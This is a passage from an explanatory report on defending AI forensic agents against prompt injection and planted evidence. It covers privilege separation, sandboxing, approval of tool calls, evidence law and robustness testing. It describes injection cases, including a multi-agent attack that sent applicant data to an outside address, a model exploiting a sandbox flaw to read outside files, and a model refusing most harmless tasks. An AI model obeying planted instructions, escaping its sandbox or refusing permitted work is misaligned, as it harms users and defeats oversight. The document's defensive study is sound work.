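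One document contains a planted instruction telling the agent to contact an outside server. The quarantined model reads it and may try to comply, but it has no tools, and the program has no step that uses the network. If the model writes an address where the date should be, the software rejects the answer. The agent goes on to the next document as planned, without contacting the server.

With a different aim, the instruction could still lead the quarantined model to answer that this document is not an invoice, which would leave the document out of the table. The other documents would be unaffected, since they go to the model separately. The program can save rejected documents in a second list, which the examiner can sample to check for such omissions.

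The manager has also planted a false claim by altering an invoice to name a colleague as the approver. The quarantined model reads the name correctly, and the program copies it into the right column. The report therefore points to an innocent person, even though every part of the system has worked as its designers intended.

Researchers who design such systems acknowledge this limit. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which analyses agent designs mathematically, finds that splitting the models stops injected tool calls but not injected content in a value the plan uses. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a similar defence and excludes attacks that only change the wording of an answer, such as planted text that makes a travel assistant praise a particular place. Such attacks are more serious in forensics, where the agent's product is its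 written answer.

CaMeL's tags could still help the examiner, because the interpreter records that the approver's name came only from a file on the suspect's laptop. A forensic version could require the report to say that "the invoice names" this person, rather than present the approver's identity as an established fact. A stricter rule could require a match in a source the suspect did not control, such as the company's accounting server. No published system appears to do this. Someone would have to decide which sources count as independent, and the tag would show where the name came from but not whether it was correct.

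### When one agent reports to another

Large investigations may use several agents, for example one that searches a disk and another that drafts the report. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that CaMeL's guarantee can fail in a multi-agent system even if every agent uses CaMeL.

The researchers built three agents on GPT-5.2. One coordinated the work, one read a database of job applicants, and one sent messages. The user asked the agents to summarize the applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to send the applicants' details to an outside address. The first two agents followed their plans exactly. But the coordinator put the database text into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent therefore included an extra email in its plan and sent the data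 to the outside address.

All the attacks that succeeded against CaMeL on MultiAgentDojo worked this way, by passing untrusted data across a boundary where it became a trusted request. The researchers also proved that in any hierarchy of two or more agents with at least one untrusted source, untrusted data changes the plan for at least one user request. The proof assumes that users can ask for any tool and can ask for one tool's output to go to the next.

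Their remedy gives agents one channel for instructions, which may not depend on any tool's output, and another for data, which never reaches the receiving agent's planner. This reduced the attack success rate on MultiAgentDojo from 0.2 percent to zero but lowered usefulness on the professional tasks by about another three percentage points. A laboratory lacks this protection if its search agent passes findings to a report-writing agent in ordinary prose.

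### Isolating the workstation

The remaining defences limit the damage an agent can do once planted text has taken control of it. The operating system or the network enforces them, so they don't depend on how the model behaves.

Breitinger and colleagues recommend mounting the evidence read-only, so that the operating system blocks any attempt to change it. They also suggest running the agent in a container, a sandbox that gives it access only to selected files. The container alone isn't enough, because the case data must be inside it for the agent to work, and an agent with write access could still damage that data.

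The researchers propose that Autopsy provide its own write tool to replace the general file server that examiners now attach for saving notes. The tool would save files only in a subfolder of the case, prevent overwriting of existing files, and cap the size or number of files. This would limit the damage but would not have prevented the false warning in their second experiment, where the server could already write to only one folder. A tool that automatically labelled each file as an agent's unverified note would at least make such a warning less convincing.

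Blocking outbound connections defeats the attack in which the agent alerts the suspect, but some forensic programs have to contact a licence server on the local network. Breitinger and colleagues advise a firewall rule that permits only such services, though they accept that a more sophisticated attack might exploit even those. If the model runs in the cloud, the laboratory must also allow connections to the provider.

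A live investigation also needs restrictions on the computers under examination, such as the investigator role that Nakajima recommends for Velociraptor. He presents the role in his Black Hat Asia slides as one of several layers of defense, since no single safeguard is sufficient.

Sandboxes also have flaws. Anthropic reported that an external tester saw its Mythos 5.1 model exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside the sandbox. The company rated the incident as low in severity. As agents get better at finding such weaknesses, a laboratory has more reason to combine a sandbox with a separate, disconnected machine.

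These measures protect the machine and the evidence, but they leave the agent's conclusion as exposed to planted evidence as before. Restricting the tools does rule out some paths the analysis could take, yet a read-only agent can still skip a folder it should have examined.

### Approving each call

In principle, having the examiner approve each tool call protects the machine and the course of the analysis, because the examiner sees every step before it happens. That protection ends once the examiner uses LM Studio's option to allow everything.

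Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that many users can't tell what a technical command will do, and that an attacker can make a harmful command look ordinary. They also note that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Willison mentions that Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged, so expertise is not reliable protection.

A better arrangement is for software to allow calls that only read the case and ask for approval only before those that write a file, run a command or use the network. In the second Autopsy experiment, this would have removed the long series of read requests that came before the one request that mattered. CaMeL goes further by asking only when its rules don't determine whether a call is allowed. Someone has to write and maintain those rules, which its developers count among its main drawbacks.

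Nakajima also suggests checking whether the agent's answer follows the required format, contains suspicious commands and stays within the expected scope. This could catch an agent that has been taken over, but a well-formatted answer that leaves out the malicious task would pass.

### Treating refusals as inconclusive

To guard against malware that provokes refusals, ESET recommends running further checks when a model gives no answer, and not letting any model decide alone that code is safe. For a forensic agent, this means treating a refusal or aborted run as inconclusive and referring it to a person.

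The software has to be able to record such a result. A field restricted to yes or no has no place for it, and a careless programmer may let a missing answer default to "no". The field needs a third value for items the model did not finish. That value should also cover files too long for the model, parser crashes and answers in the wrong format, all of which can happen without planted evidence. The record should include the reason, because a refusal over one odd passage in a spreadsheet needs different attention from a corrupted video.

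Reading each item separately also limits the effect of a refusal to one document, whereas an agent that reads everything in one session may abandon the whole examination.

The rule could create a lot of work. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks on MultiAgentDojo, perhaps because the model associated the test environment with attacks. Seized evidence may look at least as suspicious. If a model refused that often in casework, more than half of its assignments would return to the examiner, and the laboratory would need a different model or an agreement with the provider. Silently treating the refused items as irrelevant would be much worse, because it would mistake unexamined items for harmless ones, the specific error the rule guards against.

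### The objection from open-ended investigation

An investigator rarely knows at the start what the important question will be. A nickname in a chat can lead to a second phone number, then to a payment, then to a company nobody had heard of. An agent that has to write its whole program before reading any evidence can't follow such a trail, so privilege separation arguably removes the main reason for using an agent.

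Papers on these designs largely acknowledge this limitation. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that when an agent answers questions from a database, its model can't judge whether the results are sufficient without seeing them. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes privilege separation as impractical for some tasks because of the loss in usefulness. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the plan depends on the data, and found that it does in 22 of them. Such tasks probably make up a larger share of forensic work, since investigators spend much of their time following leads.

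But many leads are of a predictable kind. A planner that has never seen the chats can still write a program that extracts every phone number from them and looks up each one in the call records. The program treats the numbers only as data, and no model with tools has to read the surrounding messages. A planted number could waste time but couldn't change the procedure.

When leads are less predictable, the examiner and the agent can work in rounds. The agent runs one fixed program and reports the results, the examiner decides what looks promising, and the agent writes a new program for the next question. The examiner therefore makes the decision whenever the evidence changes the direction of the inquiry. A person is unlikely to obey an instruction addressed to a machine, but a planted claim can still lead the examiner to choose badly, and working in rounds is slower.

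The examiner may also let an unrestricted agent explore a copy of the evidence in a disposable sandbox with no network. This protects the machine, but planted evidence can still mislead the analysis and its conclusion. Breitinger and colleagues advise treating a model's output as a hypothesis to verify, and the examiner can do that here by checking each finding against its source and discarding the false ones. These checks don't reveal evidence the agent missed, so free exploration can add leads to a systematic, file-by-file search but can't replace it.

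The objection is therefore strongest against applying one strict design to every task. An agent needs little freedom to translate a request into a command, sort files or fill in a timeline, so a laboratory loses little by restricting it. Following a trail through unfamiliar material requires more freedom, which is safer to give on an isolated copy than on a live network. On live computers, a wrong command may be impossible to undo, so a person should keep the permission to act even if the agent can freely read and suggest.

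## Forensic practice and law: human review and admissibility

No defensive design can determine whether a plausible statement in the evidence is true, so all of them leave that judgement to the examiner, as vendors such as Cellebrite also do. Human review protects a defendant only if examiners check the right things and keep records that let others check their work.

### How people check automated results

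Breitinger and colleagues take the idea of automation bias from a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. Students monitored instruments in a simulated flight task. Some also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses, and it was usually right. Students with the aid often missed events that it failed to announce (errors of omission). They also followed wrong recommendations when reliable instruments showed something else (errors of commission). Students without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

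Both errors have counterparts in forensics. An examiner may never look for a message that the agent left out, or may accept the agent's suspicion of a harmless message.

The experiment doesn't give an error rate for forensic laboratories. Examiners have more training than students and may have to defend a finding under cross-examination. But they also have far more material to review, and a person who plants a false claim tries to make it look acceptable, whereas the aid's mistakes weren't designed to deceive.

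Cellebrite's *10 Best Practices For AI-Assisted Investigations* (2026) suggests that teams are more sceptical and careful when they view AI as a way to find patterns rather than a source of truth. This is plausible, but the company bases it on its work with customers, not on an experiment. Cellebrite also advises teams to try AI on one narrow task and compare the results with their traditional process before expanding its use. A laboratory that did this could measure how many of the agent's mistakes its reviewers miss, at least on untampered evidence.

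### What the examiner has to look at

An examiner could have exposed the agent's error about the rhinoceros photographs by opening either picture. In the bribery example, the agent read the forged invoice correctly, so an examiner who checked the finding against the invoice would not discover the forgery and might trust the false finding more. To discover it, the examiner would need a record the manager did not control, just as Arsenal needed the intruder's logs to explain the letters on Rona Wilson's laptop.

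An examiner who opens the PDF in an ordinary viewer won't see the invisible instruction that the model received. Forensic software could reveal it by displaying the extracted text beside the page and highlighting any differences.

Human review is most dependable when the examiner opens the item, sees the same content the model received, and compares it with an independent record. An examiner can do this for 30 findings in a report, but not for every message behind a summary of a long chat log.

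### Omissions leave no link to follow

Cellebrite advises that every finding should link to its source evidence. These links make false statements easy to catch. If a report wrongly describes a message about a birthday party as arranging a drug sale, the examiner can open the message and see the error within seconds.

If an agent leaves out a message, its report has no finding about that message and no link to it. An examiner could open every source in the report, confirm that each one supports the text, and still miss the most important evidence on the phone. When the agent in Nakajima's Velociraptor study reported no threat, its answer included no suspicious item for the analyst to check.

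One remedy is for an examiner to review a random sample of what the agent passed over. This is a reasonable way to find out whether the agent is careless in general, but it will probably miss a few items that someone deliberately hid. Suppose the agent marks 50,000 messages as irrelevant, and an examiner reads 300 of them at random without finding anything relevant. The examiner can be about 95 percent confident that no more than 1 percent of the messages, or 500, are relevant. If the suspect had hidden a single incriminating message among the 50,000, the sample would have had a 0.6 percent chance of including it. With 20 such messages, the chance of finding at least one would still be only about 11 percent.

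Comparison with conventional software is more promising. A keyword search or a list of scheduled tasks gives the same result whether or not the evidence contains instructions to a model. The laboratory can list everything these tools found that the agent didn't mention. That list would have included the malicious task in Nakajima's study. But it wouldn't include a message in slang that matches no keyword, and finding such messages is one of the main reasons to use a model.

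### The American standard for expert evidence

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in US federal courts. The party calling the expert must show that the testimony will probably help the judge or jury, that it rests on sufficient facts or data, that the expert's methods are reliable, and that the expert has applied them reliably to the case. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, confirms that Rule 702 applies when an expert uses AI to reach a conclusion.

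An examiner who relies on a forensic agent may have to defend the agent's reliability as well as their own. Opposing counsel can ask whether anyone tested the method on evidence that contained planted text, since good results on clean data are weak evidence that the agent resists attack. They can also ask whether planted text on the disk in question affected the agent's answer, because an agent that is reliable on average can still be wrong in a particular case.

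The rule is less clear when no expert testifies. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), no federal rule squarely prevents a police officer from telling a jury that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, seeks a solution in the hearsay rule. The committee thinks that rule probably doesn't apply, because the rule's remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

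The committee proposed its own new rule, Rule 707, and released it for public comment in August 2025. The rule would have applied the requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert. Some commenters said there was no problem to solve yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, said parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Critics also worried that the rule would encourage this practice. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

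The committee revised the draft in May 2026. The new version covers only artificial intelligence. It would require advance notice to the other side and, ordinarily, an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. But the committee decided not to publish this version for comment until it had consulted specialists in technology and law.

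Rule 707 is still a draft. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* says the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's wider AI project.

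### What the American drafts leave out

Draft Rule 707 doesn't mention evidence that someone has altered to manipulate the system analysing it. The accompanying note lists sources of error such as bias in the underlying data, incomplete analysis and use of a system for a purpose it wasn't designed for. It tells judges to consider whether the inputs are good enough to produce a valid result, but its example is unrepresentative training data. A judge could read "inputs" to include the contents of a seized laptop, but the note doesn't prompt judges to ask who wrote those contents.

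The committee is also keeping a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve for deepfakes. It would apply when a party claims that generative AI fabricated an item of evidence. A planted instruction would usually fall outside the draft because the text is authentic. For example, the suspect may have written a note that was on the laptop when police seized it. The problem is the note's effect on the model, which a test of authenticity doesn't measure. A hand-forged letter would also fall outside the draft, but the ordinary rules on authenticity would still apply to it.

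Both draft rules apply only to evidence that a party offers in court. If planted text makes an agent skip a message that would have cleared the defendant, nobody offers the message, so neither rule applies. They also don't apply when an agent points an examiner to a photograph and the prosecution presents only the photograph. The court may then have no reason to ask what else the agent read.

### European and British requirements

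The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems, not the admissibility of evidence. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include evaluating the reliability of evidence during a criminal investigation or prosecution, if the system is intended for use by law enforcement authorities or on their behalf (European Union, 2024).

An agent that tells the police whether a letter is genuine clearly fits this description. An agent that only searches for invoices is a harder case, because finding evidence isn't the same as judging its reliability. A company investigating its own employees, or an expert working for the defence, seems to fall outside this entry.

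Unlike the American drafts, the EU AI Act addresses deliberate manipulation. In the text adopted in 2024, Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities, and it mentions inputs designed to make a model err. This could plausibly cover a planted instruction, although the article doesn't single out evidence. It fits a forged timestamp less well, because a model that reads the timestamp correctly and draws the wrong conclusion may have no vulnerability to exploit. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to remain aware of automation bias, and Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically.

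These obligations don't yet apply. They were due to take effect for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which give developers a recognised way to show that they comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). A police force buying a forensic agent therefore can't yet ask for one that meets a harmonised European standard for resisting manipulation.

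A judge in Britain has instructed expert witnesses to be transparent about their use of AI (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*). The instruction follows a recommendation by the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body. When an expert discloses that they used a model, the other side knows there is something to examine, but they also need records of what the model did in order to examine it.

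### False incrimination and unfounded doubt

Planted text can harm an innocent defendant, and in Kim and colleagues' triage experiment it caused false suspicion far more often than false clearance. Such a defendant has to show that the agent flagged them as suspicious because of the planted text, but the prosecution will usually hold the records that could prove it.

Defence lawyers could also use the mere possibility of planted text to cast doubt on sound findings. Breitinger and colleagues list discrediting the forensic tool among an adversary's objectives, and the dispute between Signal and Cellebrite showed that a tool's weaknesses can raise doubts in court even when no case is known to have been affected. A lawyer could cite even a planted instruction that had no effect on the model.

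Courts already face a similar problem with deepfakes, which let people dismiss genuine recordings as fakes, an effect commentators call the "liar's dividend". The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules believes existing rules can deal with it and cites two cases. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeal court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because nobody had connected it to the messages in that case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a court overturned a judgment for the defendant after the defendant's lawyer had argued without basis that the plaintiff's videos were manufactured.

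Draft Rule 901(c) would set a similar threshold. A party claiming that an item is a deepfake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. The committee sees no need to adopt the rule yet, partly because only 15 judges in a survey reported dealing with deepfake issues.

The same approach could work for planted text. A lawyer would be entitled to an answer after pointing to an instruction on the disk and a log showing that the agent had opened that file, but not after merely saying that language models are easy to fool. This would be unfair if the laboratory had kept no log. The defendant would need the records to meet the threshold and couldn't get them without meeting it. The laboratory therefore has to disclose its records before any such test applies.

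### Records for the defence

The note to draft Rule 707 suggests that judges consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. It doesn't list the records, but the experiments on planted text indicate which ones matter for a forensic agent.

| Record | What a defence expert could check with it |
|---|---|
| The disk image and its hash | Whether the evidence contains planted text, and whether it is the same evidence the agent examined |
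| The examiner's requests and the vendor's standing instructions | Whether the wording left the agent open to planted text or encouraged a particular answer |
| The model's exact version and settings | Whether a second run uses the same system |
| Every tool call, with its parameters and the full text returned | What the agent read, what it never opened, and whether planted text came before a change of course |
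| The examiner's approvals | Whether a person allowed a harmful action, and what they could see at the time |
| All outputs, including drafts, refusals and unfinished items | Whether the report left out something that the agent had found or failed to process |

Details that may look trivial can change the results, as the wording of the request did in Nakajima's study and the model's "thinking" mode did in the attacks on Autopsy. An examiner who reports only that they "used AI to review the messages" leaves out both.

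The tool calls are probably the most valuable record because they show which files the agent opened and which it didn't. The expert can then read the unopened files, or look for an instruction in the last file the agent read before it stopped searching. The model's written reasoning is also worth keeping, although it doesn't prove why the model acted as it did.

With these records, a defence expert can repeat the analysis on two copies of the evidence, one with the suspicious passage removed. The expert would need to run the agent many times on each copy, because its answers can vary between runs. If the agent flagged the defendant's message in 18 of 20 runs with the passage and in one of 20 without it, the passage very probably caused the finding. If the agent flagged the message equally often in both copies, the prosecution could use the results to answer a claim that the passage had misled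 it.

Repeating the analysis may be impossible if the model ran in the cloud and its provider has since withdrawn it. A laboratory that runs an open model on its own computers can avoid this problem by storing the model file with a hash, as it does the disk image, although small local models may be easier to mislead. If the original model is gone, an expert can still use the saved tool results to check whether the evidence supports the agent's answer, but cannot test how often the agent would have given that answer.

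Vendors may object to disclosing their standing instructions, both for commercial reasons and because a copy given to one defendant could help suspects in later cases practise attacks. A court could limit this risk by giving the instructions to an independent expert under a confidentiality order. The committee's note also mentions research licences that let opponents and independent evaluators use the system. An expert with such a licence could test the system without publishing how it works, but the laboratory would still have to supply the records of what the agent did in the case.

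## How robustness could be tested

A defence expert with access to a forensic agent still needs a method for testing it. Forensic software has had one since 2000, when NIST, the US standards institute, set up the Computer Forensics Tool Testing program (CFTT) to write requirements, test methods and test data (Lyle, *NIST Perspective and Programs*, 2018).

### From testing tools to testing agents

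NIST's *Methodology Overview* (2017) divides an investigation into separate functions, such as write blocking, disk imaging and string searching. For each function, NIST staff and law enforcement officers draft requirements and test cases, invite public comment and revise the draft. NIST then runs the cases that fit a particular tool and writes a report. The vendor and a steering committee from law enforcement review the report before the Department of Homeland Security publishes it.

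*AutoDFBench 1.0* (Wickramasekara, Mihiranga and colleagues, 2025) automates the tests for five of these functions, with 63 test cases and 10,968 scenarios that have known answers. Fifteen of the cases use manipulated files from the Windows registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. Some of these files contain hidden entries. NIST requires a registry tool to notify the user of abnormal information, so CFTT already covers some anti-forensics against conventional software.

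In *Anti-forensics* (2013), Wundram, Freiling and Moch argued that tool testing had to account for malicious adversaries. They presented a code injection attack on a commercial analysis tool, which they described as the first of its kind. Moxie Marlinspike published his findings about Cellebrite eight years later.

Adding planted text to the existing test cases would not be enough to test an agent. CFTT tests one function at a time, but an agent combines many, and a note in one file can change what it reports about another, as in the experiment with the rhinoceros photographs. CFTT also aims to establish that tools "consistently produce accurate and objective test results", according to NIST's *Computer Forensics Tool Testing Program (CFTT)* (2017). A conventional parser normally gives the same output each time it reads the same file, but an agent's answers can vary between runs, so testers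 have to repeat each case and report a rate. That rate can go out of date without warning, because a provider can update a cloud model while the forensic product that uses it stays the same.

### What existing benchmarks measure

Some benchmarks measure resistance to prompt injection and others measure forensic skill. Breitinger and colleagues reviewed three of the best-known injection benchmarks:

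- AgentDojo uses fixed rules to check the state of the simulated environment after each run, for instance whether the agent sent an email for the attacker. Its developers avoided using a model as the judge because planted text could mislead the judge as easily as the agent.
- InjecAgent reports a success rate that leaves out incoherent answers, so that a model too confused to carry out an attack doesn't appear resistant to it.
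- LLMail-Inject is a competition in which participants adapt their attacks to the defences they face, at several levels of difficulty.

These benchmarks follow planted text as far as an action, but they contain no forensic case and ask for no forensic finding.

*DFIR-Metric* (Cherif, Bisztray and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on digital forensics, using 700 multiple-choice questions, 150 investigative puzzles and 500 string searches on disk images from CFTT. GPT-4.1 answered 93 percent of the questions correctly but completed only one of the string searches. Those scores are now out of date, but the scoring rule for the puzzles is still useful. A correct answer earns one point, a skipped puzzle earns none and a wrong answer loses two. GPT-4o scored higher than GPT-4.1 despite having one fewer correct answer, because it skipped 18 puzzles while GPT-4.1 attempted them all and got 103 wrong.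 Forensic laboratories have similar priorities, since an examiner can follow up an item marked inconclusive more easily than a confident error.

DFIR-Metric deliberately leaves out reporting, the stage that Breitinger and colleagues consider the most sensitive, and it doesn't measure resistance to planted text.

Several benchmarks from 2026 come closer, but none appears to follow planted text from the evidence to a forensic conclusion. *OpenSec* (2026) tests whether agents that respond to break-ins take the right steps to contain an attack. Their possible actions include isolating a computer and blocking a domain, according to Promptfoo, which keeps a database of such research. Because every scenario contains planted text, a wrong decision could result from that text or from an ordinary mistake by the agent. *NetInjectBench* (2026) plants text in the records of people who run computer networks.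 It covers several risks, including the unsafe dismissal of a security alert, which resembles a false clearance.

Other new benchmarks focus on investigation. *APTInvestBench* (2026) gives an agent three unverified alerts, some of which may be unrelated to the break-in. *DiagChain* (2026) has an agent reconstruct an attack from clean, noisy or raw versions of the same evidence. *AMLBench* (2026) uses real cases of stolen cryptocurrency, where testers can check the answer against public transaction records. In these tests, an agent must work through irrelevant or incomplete records, which is a different problem from handling records written to deceive it.

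Kim and colleagues did measure the effect of planted text on a forensic label, but only for individual messages and not for whole cases.

### Building evidence with known contents

Testers need disk images whose contents they know. Plankl, Göbel and Baier (2026) point out in *Addressing the dataset gap problem with Generative AI* that real ones are scarce because of data protection and restrictions on police data. They used language models to write scenarios for ForTrace, a program that generates forensic traces. Such programs usually carry out a scenario inside a virtual machine, so the operating system produces many of the traces itself.

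Plankl and colleagues had to switch from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini because the older model could not reliably keep complex scenarios coherent. Incoherence would seriously undermine a test of false suspicion, because an agent has good reason to suspect a supposedly innocent user who appears to be in two cities at once, even without any planted text.

A test's answer key may also omit relevant evidence. DiagChain's reference answers cite 1,533 items of evidence and leave another 11,300 uncited. Its developers warn that the uncited items are not necessarily harmless, because raw logs may contain relevant records that nobody labelled. An agent that reports an uncited item could therefore be right even though the answer key counts it as wrong.

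Each altered image needs a clean counterpart that is otherwise identical. Canale's simulator of a company's logs produces such pairs by drawing any additions from a separate stream of random numbers, so the version with planted text differs from the clean one only in what was added. Testers could do the same for disk images by generating both versions from one scenario.

A useful control would be a third version with neutral text of the same length in the same place. Adding any file changes how much an agent reads and in what order, and order alone can change a model's decision. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026), seven models judged whether to allow 98 actions proposed by agents. When the researchers rearranged the same evidence, six of the models changed their decisions on 17 to 91 percent of the actions.

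The disk images also shouldn't accidentally reveal the answers. Canale checked whether identifiers, such as account or device names, could reveal which events in his simulation belonged to attacks. They were no better than guessing, with a score of 0.50 where 1 is perfect. A similar check on disk images could show, for example, whether the altered versions all have later creation dates.

### Scoring the report and the actions

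A test of a forensic agent needs to measure at least four separate rates, because a single success rate would hide the large difference Kim and colleagues found between false suspicion and false clearance.

| Outcome | Images to count | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| False suspicion | Those in which the targeted item is innocent | The report presents the item as incriminating |
| False clearance | Those in which the targeted item is incriminating | The report omits the item or dismisses it |
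| Unauthorised action | All, with the agent's permissions stated | The agent writes a file, runs a command or contacts an address without authority |
| Inconclusive run | All | The agent refuses, crashes or doesn't finish |

For the first two rates, testers should score the final report, since an agent may recover from an early mistake or make a new one while drafting. Software can do most of the scoring if the agent submits a structured list of findings with its prose. *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (2026) gives every artifact a fixed identifier so that an examiner can trace a finding to its source. With these identifiers, a program can check whether the report includes the incriminating message and whether it accuses anyone based on an innocent one.

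To check the agent's actions, the program can compare the workstation before and after the run and examine the network log. *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual*, an essay from the research organisation TAIRC, recommends distinguishing between actions the model only proposes, actions another safeguard blocks and actions the agent completes. If a firewall stops a request to an outside address, the model has failed but the laboratory's defences have worked. Counting only completed actions would make the model look safer than it is, which could badly mislead a laboratory without that firewall.

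Scoring by fixed rules has weaknesses too. In DFIR-Metric, a misplaced bracket could invalidate a correct answer. Plankl and colleagues criticise *Towards a standardized methodology and dataset*, the proposal for scoring timeline analysis, for relying on BLEU, a measure of how much wording two texts share. "The user deleted the file" and "the user never deleted the file" share most of their words but have opposite meanings. A structured list also can't show when a summary mentions an attack but plays it down, a frequent failure in Pandey and Bhujang's tests. To catch this, people could read a sample of the reports without knowing which images contained planted text.

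Inconclusive runs need their own category because they can make a poor system look secure. Bounite and Iklassov describe runs in which the server rejected every request and the benchmark reported an attack success rate of zero. They also found that two defences lowered the success rate on some agents, but that 35 to 69 percent of the attacks these defences stopped had ended without the agent calling any tool. In those cases the agent may have resisted the attack, or it may have stopped working. Testers therefore also need to measure whether the agent completes its ordinary task on both clean and altered images.

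The four weaknesses that Breitinger and colleagues proposed for the SOLVE-IT knowledge base fit this scheme. An omitted result can be a false clearance, a fabricated result can be a false suspicion, and the two weaknesses that involve lost data result from unauthorised actions. SOLVE-IT classifies each weakness by the kind of error it can cause, such as an incomplete result, and can link it to countermeasures. A laboratory could therefore use the entry as a checklist for its tests. But all four weaknesses concern planted instructions, so a laboratory that tested only these would not find out whether its agent treats a forged invoice as genuine.

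### Success above the ordinary error rate

Agents make mistakes on clean evidence, so the raw share of wrong answers on altered images exaggerates the effect of planted text. Suppose testers have 200 pairs of clean and altered images, each with one incriminating message. The agent misses the message in 12 of the clean images and 40 of the altered ones. The raw attack success rate is 20 percent, but the agent misses 6 percent without any attack, so the increase due to the planted text is 14 percentage points.

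Comparing the pairs gives more detail. If the agent missed nine messages in both versions, it missed 31 only in the altered version and three only in the clean one. The difference, 28 out of 200, is the same 14 points. Testers should report both counts along with the difference, because planted text can sometimes make an agent more suspicious and so improve its answer. If both counts were 31, the increase would be zero even though the text might have affected many cases.

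Some of these changes may also be unrelated to the planted text. Bounite and Iklassov ran a standard security benchmark with different random seeds, which changed the order in which the agent saw its tools. This altered up to 17 percent of an agent's verdicts. Many of the changes cancelled out, so the overall success rate moved by no more than five points, but a shift of that size is enough to distort a comparison. One defence appeared to lower a model's attack success rate by 4.5 points with one seed and by 1.8 with another.

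They propose a strict rule for such comparisons. Testers measure the share of verdicts that an irrelevant change alters in each of the two conditions, and add the two shares. They attribute an effect to the attack or defence only if it exceeds this sum in both of two runs. In the example above, if reordering the files changed 5 percent of verdicts on the clean images and 6 percent on the altered ones, the threshold would be 11 points, so an effect of 14 points in both runs would pass.

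The rule guards against the worst case, so it can miss small but real effects. Averaging over several random orders is more sensitive. In simulations with one Llama model, the averaged test detected an artificial three-point effect every time, while McNemar's test on single runs detected it 29.5 percent of the time.

### How many trials are enough

Testers may see no successful attacks at all, as happened in several of Nakajima's sets of 50 trials. This doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If an attack succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that it fails in 50 independent trials is (1 − *p*)^50. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

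*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

If the true success rate were 5.8 percent, a tester would see 50 failures in a row about one time in 20, so the tester can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no higher than that. The limit of about 7 percent given earlier for the same result comes from a two-sided interval, which allows for error in both directions. A single success in the 50 trials would raise the one-sided limit to 9.1 percent.

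Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes 299 trials without a success, and showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes 2,995. That many trials take little compute if the agent only labels messages, but can take a lot if each trial is a whole investigation. In AMLBench, GPT-6 Astra used 354 tool calls and 7.13 million tokens to investigate the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, so 299 runs of that case would take about 2.1 billion tokens. The Cashio case took only 40 calls and 0.1 million tokens. Testers could run many small cases and use a few large ones to check whether the results hold.

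The calculation assumes the trials are independent. In Bounite and Iklassov's main experiment, repeating a run with the same seed on the same server gave identical verdicts, so 50 repeats would have given no more information than one. Even when the verdicts vary, 50 runs on one disk image show only how the agent handles that image and that planted text. A laboratory would learn more about its future cases from one run on each of 50 different images.

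### Fixed and adaptive tests

A fixed test uses the same planted text for every system, so testers can use it to compare products and to check whether an update has made an agent worse. But a developer can tune a product to a known set of attacks without making it generally more resistant.

In an adaptive test, the attackers study the system and revise their attacks. Published defences have fared much worse against adaptive attackers than against fixed attacks. A laboratory that has seen only results from fixed attacks should therefore treat a low attack success rate as a best case.

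Testers could combine the two approaches by using the three levels of knowledge described by Breitinger and colleagues. A fixed test represents a suspect who knows only that an investigation might happen. To represent a suspect who has guessed which product will be used, testers could let a team practise on a copy of the software, then score the team's work using disk images and examiner's questions it has never seen. The results for each kind of suspect could be reported separately, following the precedent of LLMail-Inject's graduated levels.

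The result of an adaptive test depends on who attacks the system and for how long, so a report that "no attack succeeded" is of little use unless it includes the number of attempts, the attackers' access and the system version. Testers should also plant false claims in the evidence, because a team that only tries to trigger forbidden tool calls might find no fault in a design such as CaMeL, even though the system could still repeat forged evidence in its reports.

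### A check before each case

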